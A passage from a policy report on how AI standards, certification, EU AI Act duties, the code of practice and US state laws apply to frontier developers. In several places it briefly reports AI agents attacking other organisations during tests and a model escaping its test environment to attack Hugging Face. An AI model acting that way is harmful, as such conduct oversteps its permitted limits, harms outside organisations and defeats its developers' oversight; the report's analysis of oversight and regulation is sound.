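Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, but a company with a policy department can respond to far more drafts than a small charity or a university researcher. NIST also gets organised help from its AI consortium, whose new structure has six task groups covering testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, measurement science, the bias and limitations of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. FedScoop reports that NIST accepts suitable new members on a first-come, first-served basis. This doesn't ensure a balance between companies and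 everyone else.

### What the main documents ask for

The documents differ most in how close they get to the risks of frontier models.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published in 2023; companies can get a certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How to find, measure and deal with AI risks | First edition published in 2023; the 2025 AI Action Plan called for a revision |
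| NIST generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | How to apply the framework to generative AI | Published in 2024 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | How developers should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second draft in January 2025; no final version known |
| NIST AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmark tests | Draft released for comment in 2026; no final version known |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Secure AI agents that can work together | A CAISI programme launched in 2026, not a finished standard |

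All of these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up a management system, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks. The organisation must assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. The standard lists possible controls but, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, "does not mandate specific AI controls".

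Anthropic (2025) lists "established roles, responsibilities and oversight to maintain responsible practices" among the main elements of its certified system. An auditor can check this by asking who is responsible for a decision and reading the records of how they made it. The check doesn't limit what the company's models can do, so a developer with a very dangerous model could still meet the requirement if the right people had assessed the risk and followed the company's procedure.

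A management system should catch mistakes like the ones behind UK AISI's accident in July 2026, when nobody was watching the agents live, but only if the people running it know enough about AI agents to see the danger. A certificate is weak evidence that they do.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers similar topics. Under its four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), an organisation assigns responsibility, works out how a system might cause harm, tests for it and decides what to do. The generative AI profile adds specific guidance on 12 risks, including models making things up and helping people obtain dangerous weapons. NIST does not certify compliance with either document.

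NIST's AI 800-1 is the most relevant to frontier developers. It was written for models that could help people cause serious harm, for example by making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The drafts advise developers to predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, and measure the risk of misuse and bring it under control before release. This advice comes much closer to a rule about release than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the second draft came out days before the Biden administration ended, and it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

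CAISI's newer work is more technical. In 2026 it asked for comments on AI 800-2, its draft practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Agreed practices would be useful because small choices in testing can change a score a great deal, as the British and American tests of o1 showed. CAISI also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another's systems. The aim is partly commercial, since businesses will buy more agents if they are compatible.

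NIST is also building its own tests. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see the data in advance, they can't train their models on the answers. That would make the grades more trustworthy than scores on public tests, although a grade wouldn't commit a developer to do anything.

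### Which developers have certificates?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires an auditing firm to check its management system. The company also chooses which parts of its business the audit covers, so the scope of its certificate matters as much as whether it has one.

| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announced in January 2025 | The company's AI management system |
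| Google | First announced in December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | First obtained in March 2025 | Eight products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft Foundry |
| OpenAI | Probably none; sources conflict | – |
| xAI | None known | – |
| Meta | None known | – |

Anthropic's certificate has the clearest connection to a company that trains frontier models. Schellman, an accredited American auditing firm, issued it, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records it, providing some outside confirmation. Anthropic says the certificate independently confirms that the company has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks. The certificate does not mean that Schellman tested Claude for those risks.

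Google's certificate mainly covers products. Google Cloud first received it in late 2024 (Manfra, 2024), and the scope now includes the Gemini app. Google Cloud's description of the scope doesn't name Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Customers can therefore learn that Google has an audited system for managing the app, but not whether the auditors examined how Google DeepMind decides that a new model is safe enough to release.

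Microsoft has certified the most products. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* lists eight, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio, Security Copilot and several healthcare tools. In 2025, Microsoft announced the certificate for the models in Microsoft Foundry, which lets customers use models from Microsoft and other companies. Foundry's models at the time included OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

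An OpenAI model can be part of a certified Microsoft service even if OpenAI has no certificate, because the auditors assess how Microsoft manages the service. Customers therefore shouldn't read Microsoft's certificate as approval of how OpenAI trained the model.

The evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists independent audits of its information security and privacy, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, which customers use for security checks, lists four ISO certificates, but not 42001. However, StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), an anonymous tracking page, recorded a 42001 certificate as verified in June 2026. The same page had also linked to information about a different company, Datadog, and StackPosture had to remove the link. OpenAI's own lists are more reliable, and it would be odd for a company to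 leave out a certificate that its competitors advertise.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a completed security questionnaire for Grok, xAI's assistant. The questionnaire is a list of yes-or-no questions about security measures and is much weaker evidence than an outside audit.

A company could choose a certification scope closer to its models. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, got a certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. A frontier developer could do the same for its most capable models, although the audit still wouldn't test the models themselves.

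### Did certification change what they do?

If a standard influenced a developer, there should be evidence that the developer changed something to comply. So far, the public evidence mostly shows developers getting certificates for things they already did.

In 2026, for example, the auditor of Microsoft 365 Copilot recorded no breaches of the standard and suggested no improvements, the same result as the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. That may be because Microsoft manages the product well, but it also means the auditor didn't ask for any changes in either year.

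The standard may still have had some influence that the audit result doesn't show. A company usually prepares for months before the auditor arrives, and Microsoft's staff may have found and fixed problems during an internal audit in late 2025. Companies rarely publish these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the preparation made the product safer or only improved the paperwork.

Evidence from Anthropic and Google also suggests that much of the work came before ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic said its certificate built on existing work, including its safety framework, which it had published before the standard came out. Coalfire, an outside firm, assessed Google Cloud against both the ISO standard and NIST's framework. In a quotation published by Google Cloud, the assessor said it was immediately clear that Google had been working on responsible AI for a long time.

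Companies have a commercial reason to get certified against AI standards. Banks, hospitals and government departments often have to check a supplier before they buy from it, and a certificate saves both sides time. Google Cloud uses its page on ISO/IEC 42001 to invite potential customers to contact its sales team. Business customers that insist on a certificate may therefore influence developers more than the committee that wrote the standard does.

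Auditors limit what their certificates promise. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google, which covers a quality management standard rather than an AI one, states that auditors examine only a sample and that the certificate gives no assurance about how the organisation performs. The same limits presumably apply to AI certificates, because auditors check AI management systems in much the same way.

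### Standards in safety frameworks

A developer can also use a standard without certification, for example by building it into its safety framework. xAI's June 2026 framework refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. xAI (2026) says it reviews such standards every year and uses them in its benchmarks and safeguards.

xAI's reference to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework is a fairly weak commitment, because neither contains benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. xAI still has to choose its tests and decide which results are acceptable. The reference would be stronger evidence of influence if xAI named a particular requirement and described what it had changed to meet it.

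Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to explain how they take account of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A sentence in xAI's framework, dated the day before the law took effect, cites one source of each kind, namely NIST, ISO/IEC and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (xAI, 2025). This match suggests that xAI wrote the sentence with the law in mind, though it may have used the standards anyway. The version published six months later drops the forum's practices from that sentence.

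One company's framework cites ISO/IEC 42001 even though the company has no publicly known certificate, so neither a citation nor a certificate reliably indicates the other. This single example doesn't establish how common such references are.

Scoring what frameworks contain is more informative than counting citations. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria were adapted from risk management principles in industries where accidents can kill people, and they covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions.

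The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across them would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Hardly any had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or stated which capabilities would make them pause development. Both measures are much closer to controls on a model than anything ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

SaferAI scored the companies' public documents, which may promise more or less than the companies actually do. SaferAI also campaigns for stronger risk management, and different criteria would have produced different scores. Even so, companies would have easily scored high if their frameworks had already included established risk-management practice. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by then, and none scored above 35%, so a company can pass the ISO audit and still have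 a safety framework with large gaps.

### The developers' own guidance

Developers have turned to writing their own guidance for the detail that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on how to test frontier models, which look a little like standards but come from a very different process.

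The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from the member companies. It advises developers to consult specialists in each type of risk, vary the wording of test questions, and test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. It also recommends testing the whole product as well as the model, because filters and other safeguards affect what users can do.

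The forum's advice on marginal risk has larger consequences. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a web search gives the same instructions for an explosive, the model adds little. UK AISI's uplift studies use the same comparison, so the idea has support outside the industry. But it can favour developers, especially if each company compares its new model with similar models already on sale. Every release could then appear to add only a little risk while the total kept rising. The forum avoids part of this problem by using web search in its example and by noting that absolute risk is sometimes the better measure.

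The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains how developers decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. It describes three methods:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model that the developer already considers safe, the developer can conclude that it is probably safe too. This is quick, but it depends on the earlier judgement being right.
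- A bottleneck assessment looks for the steps that stop most people from causing serious harm. If experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can make up for that lack.
- A threat simulation tries out a large part of a harmful plan with safe substitutes. It might take the form of an uplift study in which novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks.

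A developer often starts with the least demanding method and moves to a more demanding one if the result is worrying. The forum also advises companies to keep the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, which should make it easier to report an unwelcome result.

An engineer could learn far more about testing a frontier model from this report than from ISO/IEC 42001. The forum can also publish without a vote of national bodies, so it can keep up with new models more easily. But the report mainly describes what members already do and allows for other rigorous methods that may be just as good, so a member can follow it without changing much.

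The forum published these documents for an industry audience and was open about their origin. They are more of a concern when others treat them as an independent standard. For example, if a law calls for developers to consider their industry's best practices, they may end up consulting their own advice.

### Does industry have too much influence over standards?

Critics similarly worry that companies on formal standards committees will write weak rules and then get credit for following them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards, while charities and universities supplied far fewer.

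Several rules are meant to prevent this. Only national bodies vote. Experts in an ISO/IEC working group act in a personal capacity and aren't supposed to speak for their country or employer. According to ISO, national bodies also circulate the draft widely at home before the enquiry vote and use the comments to decide how to vote. TÜV SÜD's *The path to a standard* explains that industry associations usually have seats alongside government agencies and consumer groups, but no interest group should dominate. TÜV SÜD sells certification, so it has an interest in people trusting the system.

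Other rules help people whose employers pay them to attend. Experts write the first drafts, and it is much easier to shape a text at that stage than to get 40 countries to change it later. The work can last three years, and ISO and IEC can remove experts who are persistently inactive and bar them from the same working group for a year. This is reasonable because absent experts delay the work, but a volunteer from a small charity is more likely to miss meetings than a Microsoft employee who attends as part of the job.

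The definition of consensus also leaves room for judgement. A draft can go ahead despite strong objections unless they come from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders decide who counts as important. Even a sustained objection isn't a veto. A privacy group could therefore object throughout the process and still lose, though it could appeal or try to persuade its national body to vote against the draft.

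Defenders of industry's role reply that companies have the expertise, which is largely true of frontier AI. Only a few organisations have trained a frontier model, and they know from experience which safeguards fail. A committee without them might demand tests that don't work or overlook dangers that a developer's staff see every week. The Frontier Model Forum could describe three methods of assessment in detail because its members were already using them.

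Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't justify letting them decide what counts as safe. An engineer at OpenAI may know best how to measure a model's hacking ability, but how much hacking ability is too much for a public product also concerns the hospitals and businesses that might be attacked. Standards committees often handle measurement and acceptable risk in the same text, which makes it hard to give companies more say over the first than the second.

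Most of the companies counted as "industry" on an AI committee use AI or sell ordinary software, and they may have little in common with Anthropic or xAI. A manufacturer or a bank might prefer a stricter rule for frontier developers if that made the models it buys safer. Companies can therefore hold a majority on a committee without frontier developers controlling it. Such a committee is more likely to produce a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, which suits ordinary businesses and contains little about frontier models.

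Safety institutes could weaken the argument that standards committees have to rely on developers for expertise. UK AISI's staff have seen several companies' safeguards from the inside, which no single developer's staff have done. Some of its senior people used to work for developers, and confidentiality limits what they can share, but their salaries don't depend on selling the next model. If governments paid more institute testers to sit on standards committees, the committees could write about frontier risks while depending less on the companies that create those risks.

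## When do standards and evaluations become legally binding?

A standard or test gains legal force when a law, contract or regulator refers to it, and how much force depends on the wording of the reference. No law requires a developer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or to let UK AISI test its models.

A law might require only that a developer explain how it uses standards, so a developer that hardly uses them can comply by saying so. A stronger law accepts a particular document as a good way to show compliance, and a developer that prefers another method has to persuade the regulator that its choice works as well. Contracts can be stricter than either kind of law, since a customer can insist on a certificate even if the law does not require one.

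The European Union relies on such references more than any other government, and its AI Act is the main law that applies them to frontier models.

### The presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards have legal effect under Article 40 of the AI Act because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The authorities then have to disprove compliance, according to the European Commission.

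Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a voluntary harmonised standard on data quality. If an authority thinks the company's data breaks the law, the authority has to prove it. A competitor that ignored the standard would have to show that its own approach was good enough, so following the standard is usually safer.

A standard published by a committee has this effect only after the Commission checks it against the law and cites it in the Official Journal.

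Article 40 covers general-purpose AI models as well as products like the recruitment software. But the standards now in preparation cover only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so frontier developers don't yet have a harmonised standard for their models.

### High-risk systems and frontier models

An AI system is high-risk because of its use. The category includes AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, or serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Many of these systems are small and would never count as frontier models.

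The Act's nearest term for a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A model falls into this group by default if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models in this group have duties under two articles.

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. It requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in full. The developer must:

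- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack

The duties have different start dates:

| Duties | Who has them | Start date | Document that helps to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Code of practice |
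| Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The code's safety and security chapter |
| High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | Mainly companies that supply these systems | 2 December 2027 | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Mainly companies that supply these systems | 2 August 2028 | Harmonised standards, mostly unfinished |

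Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Articles 53 and 55. This delay matters little for frontier models, because developers will have replaced nearly all of the older models by then.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any. Whoever writes the protocols that the Commission accepts will therefore have a lot of influence over how developers test their models.

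### What the code of practice requires

Until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice, provided for in Article 56, to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code with input from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Its main requirements are that they:

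- write a safety framework and keep it up to date
- always consider four risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached
- go ahead with a release only if they judge the risks acceptable
- have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions
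- send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of its release
- report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach

The rule about acceptable risk applies directly to releases, but the developer defines the levels of risk and decides whether its own model is acceptable. It can also launch the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its report.

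Much of what the code asks for was already normal practice. The first company published a safety framework in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of those frameworks included thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The code therefore turned developers' existing habits into a European expectation, which makes them harder to abandon but is weak evidence that the code changed them.

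The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer that follows it gets no presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, describes the legal effect of such codes as "limited". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its opinion.

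### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, was not on the list in September 2026.

Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but by refusing the code it gave up the easiest way to show that it does.

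*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign and can still do business in Europe, so the American government exaggerated when it accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But a code that reduces a company's legal risk isn't entirely voluntary.

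A signature also doesn't show that a company had met every commitment when it signed. The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time, for example to strengthen their cybersecurity.

### Why the European standards ran late

CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that write most European standards, set up their joint AI committee in June 2021. In 2023, the Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by August 2025, but by April CEN-CENELEC expected to finish them in 2026, according to Euronews (2025).

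The size of the job was part of the reason. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts about working methods, governance and who could take part. Some wanted to finish in time for the law, while others worried that rushing would produce poor standards without broad support.

In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up its work on standards. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the first public vote could skip the final one. The committee would deal with comments from that first vote in the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore be published before the committee had answered known objections. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members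 warned this might undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and checks that a supplier of AI systems uses to comply with the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists a Commission decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal and applies from 14 October 2026. If that is right, the standard now provides a presumption of conformity with duties that don't start for another year.

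ISO/IEC 42001 resembles EN 18286 but can't replace it. The Commission says the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match what the AI Act requires. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft therefore get no presumption of conformity with the Act from their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

Other standards are further behind. Several may not arrive until April 2027, and the Commission has been drafting temporary guidelines in case they take even longer, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

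### How the delay moved the law

Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, which would have left companies with detailed duties but without the standards meant to explain how to meet them. In July 2026 EU lawmakers passed the Omnibus, which moved the rules for uses such as recruitment to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Their main reasons included the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

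The standards bodies thus had a large effect on the law by missing their deadline, whether or not anyone intended it. When a law depends on a committee's work, anyone who slows the committee may also delay the law, including companies that oppose it.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models. They started on time partly because the experts finished the code of practice in under a year, whereas CEN-CENELEC took about three years to publish EN 18286, its first standard for the Act. A harmonised standard for frontier models would probably also take longer than the code. If the Commission requested one in early 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286, it would appear around 2030.

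The high-risk rules may still affect frontier developers indirectly. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on an OpenAI model, for example, Article 25 of the Act will require the bank and OpenAI to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply. The bank can use that agreement to get details that OpenAI might not otherwise give it. The Omnibus made a breach of the Article 25 duty punishable by a fine.

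### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

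OpenAI and Anthropic were in touch with the Commission before these powers began. Both told officials about their agents' attacks on other organisations before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission also added 38 people to the AI Office and launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

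The AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time on 29 August. It sent developers formal requests for information about the safety and security of their models, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading reply (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

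The Commission didn't name the recipients of the safety requests at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The investigation covered the same topics as the August requests, so it may have been the same inquiry with the names made public. Virkkunen had also called a meeting of the AI Office's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents.

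A request for information can lead to a formal case, but it doesn't mean a company broke the law. As of December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a frontier developer under the Act or restricted a frontier model. Its powers may already affect developers' behaviour, since a company that expects questions about outside evaluations has a reason to arrange some. There is no public evidence yet that any company has changed a model or delayed a launch because of these powers.

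The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and has discussed this with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office could then do the work of a safety institute with a regulator's powers. Unlike UK AISI, which has to ask developers for access, the AI Office can require it. But UK AISI has far more testing experience, and the AI Office has yet to show that it can test a frontier model well.

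### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The attacks that prompted the Commission's questions happened during tests, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't apply the rules to an unreleased model.

A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

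Article 55 offers some support for this, since it requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The lawyers can reply that the article only covers models that meet the definition. Developers also often test models already on sale, where the argument for applying the Act is much stronger. A court may eventually have to settle the question.

The institutes try to test models before launch, when a developer can still change them easily. If the Act lets the Commission intervene only after a model has launched or escaped, the Commission can't use its strongest powers until that opportunity has passed. It could still withdraw a dangerous closed model, but it couldn't recall an open-weight one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

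### California makes developers follow their own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses standards. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

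The duty concerning standards is weak, because the developer can choose which standards to use and how closely to follow them. A stronger duty, in the wording METR quotes, is that a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state can therefore enforce a promise that the company made voluntarily.

Nine of the twelve frameworks METR examined in December 2025 included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. In its framework, for example, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI for releasing such a model without the promised safeguards, so the promise is a legal limit on release, although OpenAI wrote it.

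METR and SaferAI probably measured different things, which is why METR's count may seem to contradict SaferAI's finding that hardly any companies had stated which capabilities would make them pause. A company can promise to stop if a risk becomes unacceptable without defining "unacceptable", and such a promise is hard to enforce in court. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

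The law therefore discourages precise promises, because a company that makes one takes on more legal risk than a company that makes a vague promise or none. Lawyers may well advise developers to remove numbers and firm commitments from their frameworks, which would leave the public with less information.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act. The publicity from a court case would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

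SB 53 could also give federal guidance legal force. If California's Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's rules, a developer can comply by following the federal document instead. If NIST wrote suitable guidance on incident reporting, California could make it an official alternative to its own rules without giving NIST any new powers.

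### New York, Illinois and the idea of licensed auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law and also applies to large frontier developers, which will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, which should give New York more expertise than a state that relies on its attorney general alone.

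Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by providing for annual audits from 2028. An audit usually checks whether a company has done what a law or policy requires, whereas an institute tests a particular model. A company could therefore pass its audit and shortly afterward release a model that no outsider had tested.

Two Californian bills covered AI certifiers and auditors. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by certified models. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their conduct and independence. Neither bill was law at the end of 2025, and no private body appears to have certified a frontier model under SB 813 since.

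The original SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits as a reward for certification, whereas Illinois imposes a duty. That protection could be worth far more to a developer than avoiding a $1 million fine, so the reward might have been very effective. But developers would have chosen and paid the certifiers, so a certifier known to be strict might have lost customers to a more relaxed one. People harmed by a certified model would also have found it harder to get compensation, even if the certifier had done poor work.

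### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Meta had earlier refused to sign the European code.

The accord has no legal penalties, so a company can break its promise without committing an offence. The promise might still matter in law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised outside audits it never had could face such a case. A case is less likely if the company never mentions the accord to its customers.

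The accord could also become the basis for something stronger if the Super Intelligence Force backs government checks on these audits. For now, it mainly shows that all six companies accept outside audits in principle, which may make it harder for them to argue later that a law requiring one is unreasonable.

### Britain's plans

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. The government's nearest plan is to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services and their suppliers from cyberattacks. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the amendments would help protect organisations from AI-powered threats and from AI systems that people lose control of. They would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and make sure someone could properly review serious AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported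 that many details were still undecided.

The effect on frontier developers will depend on whom the amendments cover. If they apply only to hospitals, energy companies and similar organisations, a hospital attacked by an OpenAI agent would have to report it, but OpenAI might not. Neal Swaelens, head of the security company Manifold Security, made a related point about how the government defines "frontier" and "incident". He also warned that reporting rules would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents, because they had often taken months to report agents' breaches.

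Even a broad reporting duty would be a modest step, because it would inform the government after something had gone wrong but wouldn't give UK AISI access to a model before its release. It would be useful to also let the institute examine the model involved in a serious incident. Companies would find this harder to oppose than a general right to test every new model, because it would be a much smaller power.

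### One requirement under different rules

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The code of practice, however, requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched properly and found no one suitable.

The second exception is reasonable because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks. But developers could exploit it by offering evaluators too little time or money and then reporting that nobody was available. The AI Office asked about external evaluations in its first set of safety requests, so a developer that relies on the exception should expect to explain why.

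A test by a government institute could presumably help a developer meet the code's requirement. For example, OpenAI might arrange a voluntary test with UK AISI and include the results in the report it sends to Brussels. The institute would then have some legal importance in Europe even though Britain has given it no powers.

California only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer can comply by saying that they weren't involved. The disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can compare companies, and a developer with no outside evaluators might be embarrassed to admit it.

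| Rule | What it requires from outsiders | Can a developer go without them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk | Yes, under the exceptions, or by showing compliance with the Act in another way |
| California's SB 53 | A description of how the developer uses outside assessors | Yes, if it says so |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | No, once the duty starts |
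| White House accord | An external auditor | Yes, because the accord is voluntary |

### Who writes the auditors' criteria?

Auditors need a standard to compare a company against, and frontier AI has nothing comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors use. A separate body writes those accounting standards, so two auditors who look at the same accounts should reach similar conclusions.

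The simplest standard to audit against is the developer's own safety framework. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the release. This would catch a company that ignored its own rules, but it would not show whether the rules were good, and SaferAI's low scores suggest that many of them aren't.

A legislature could put the criteria into law, but a law that named a particular test would soon be out of date, just as a standard would. A better law would name a body that could revise the criteria regularly.

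Standards bodies are the obvious candidates to write the standards that laws rely on, but they have little ready on dangerous capabilities. The AI safety institutes know more about the tests. UK AISI, for example, could help decide what counts as a competent cyber evaluation, although it has been cautious about the idea that an outside test can certify a model as safe.

If neither group does the work, auditors will probably use the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. The companies would then write the criteria for their own audits, which would defeat much of the purpose of an outside audit.

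For anyone else to write them before Illinois's audits start in 2028, the work would have to begin almost immediately, even at the pace of NIST's work on its AI Risk Management Framework.

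## How do the institutes set the agenda for developers and other governments?

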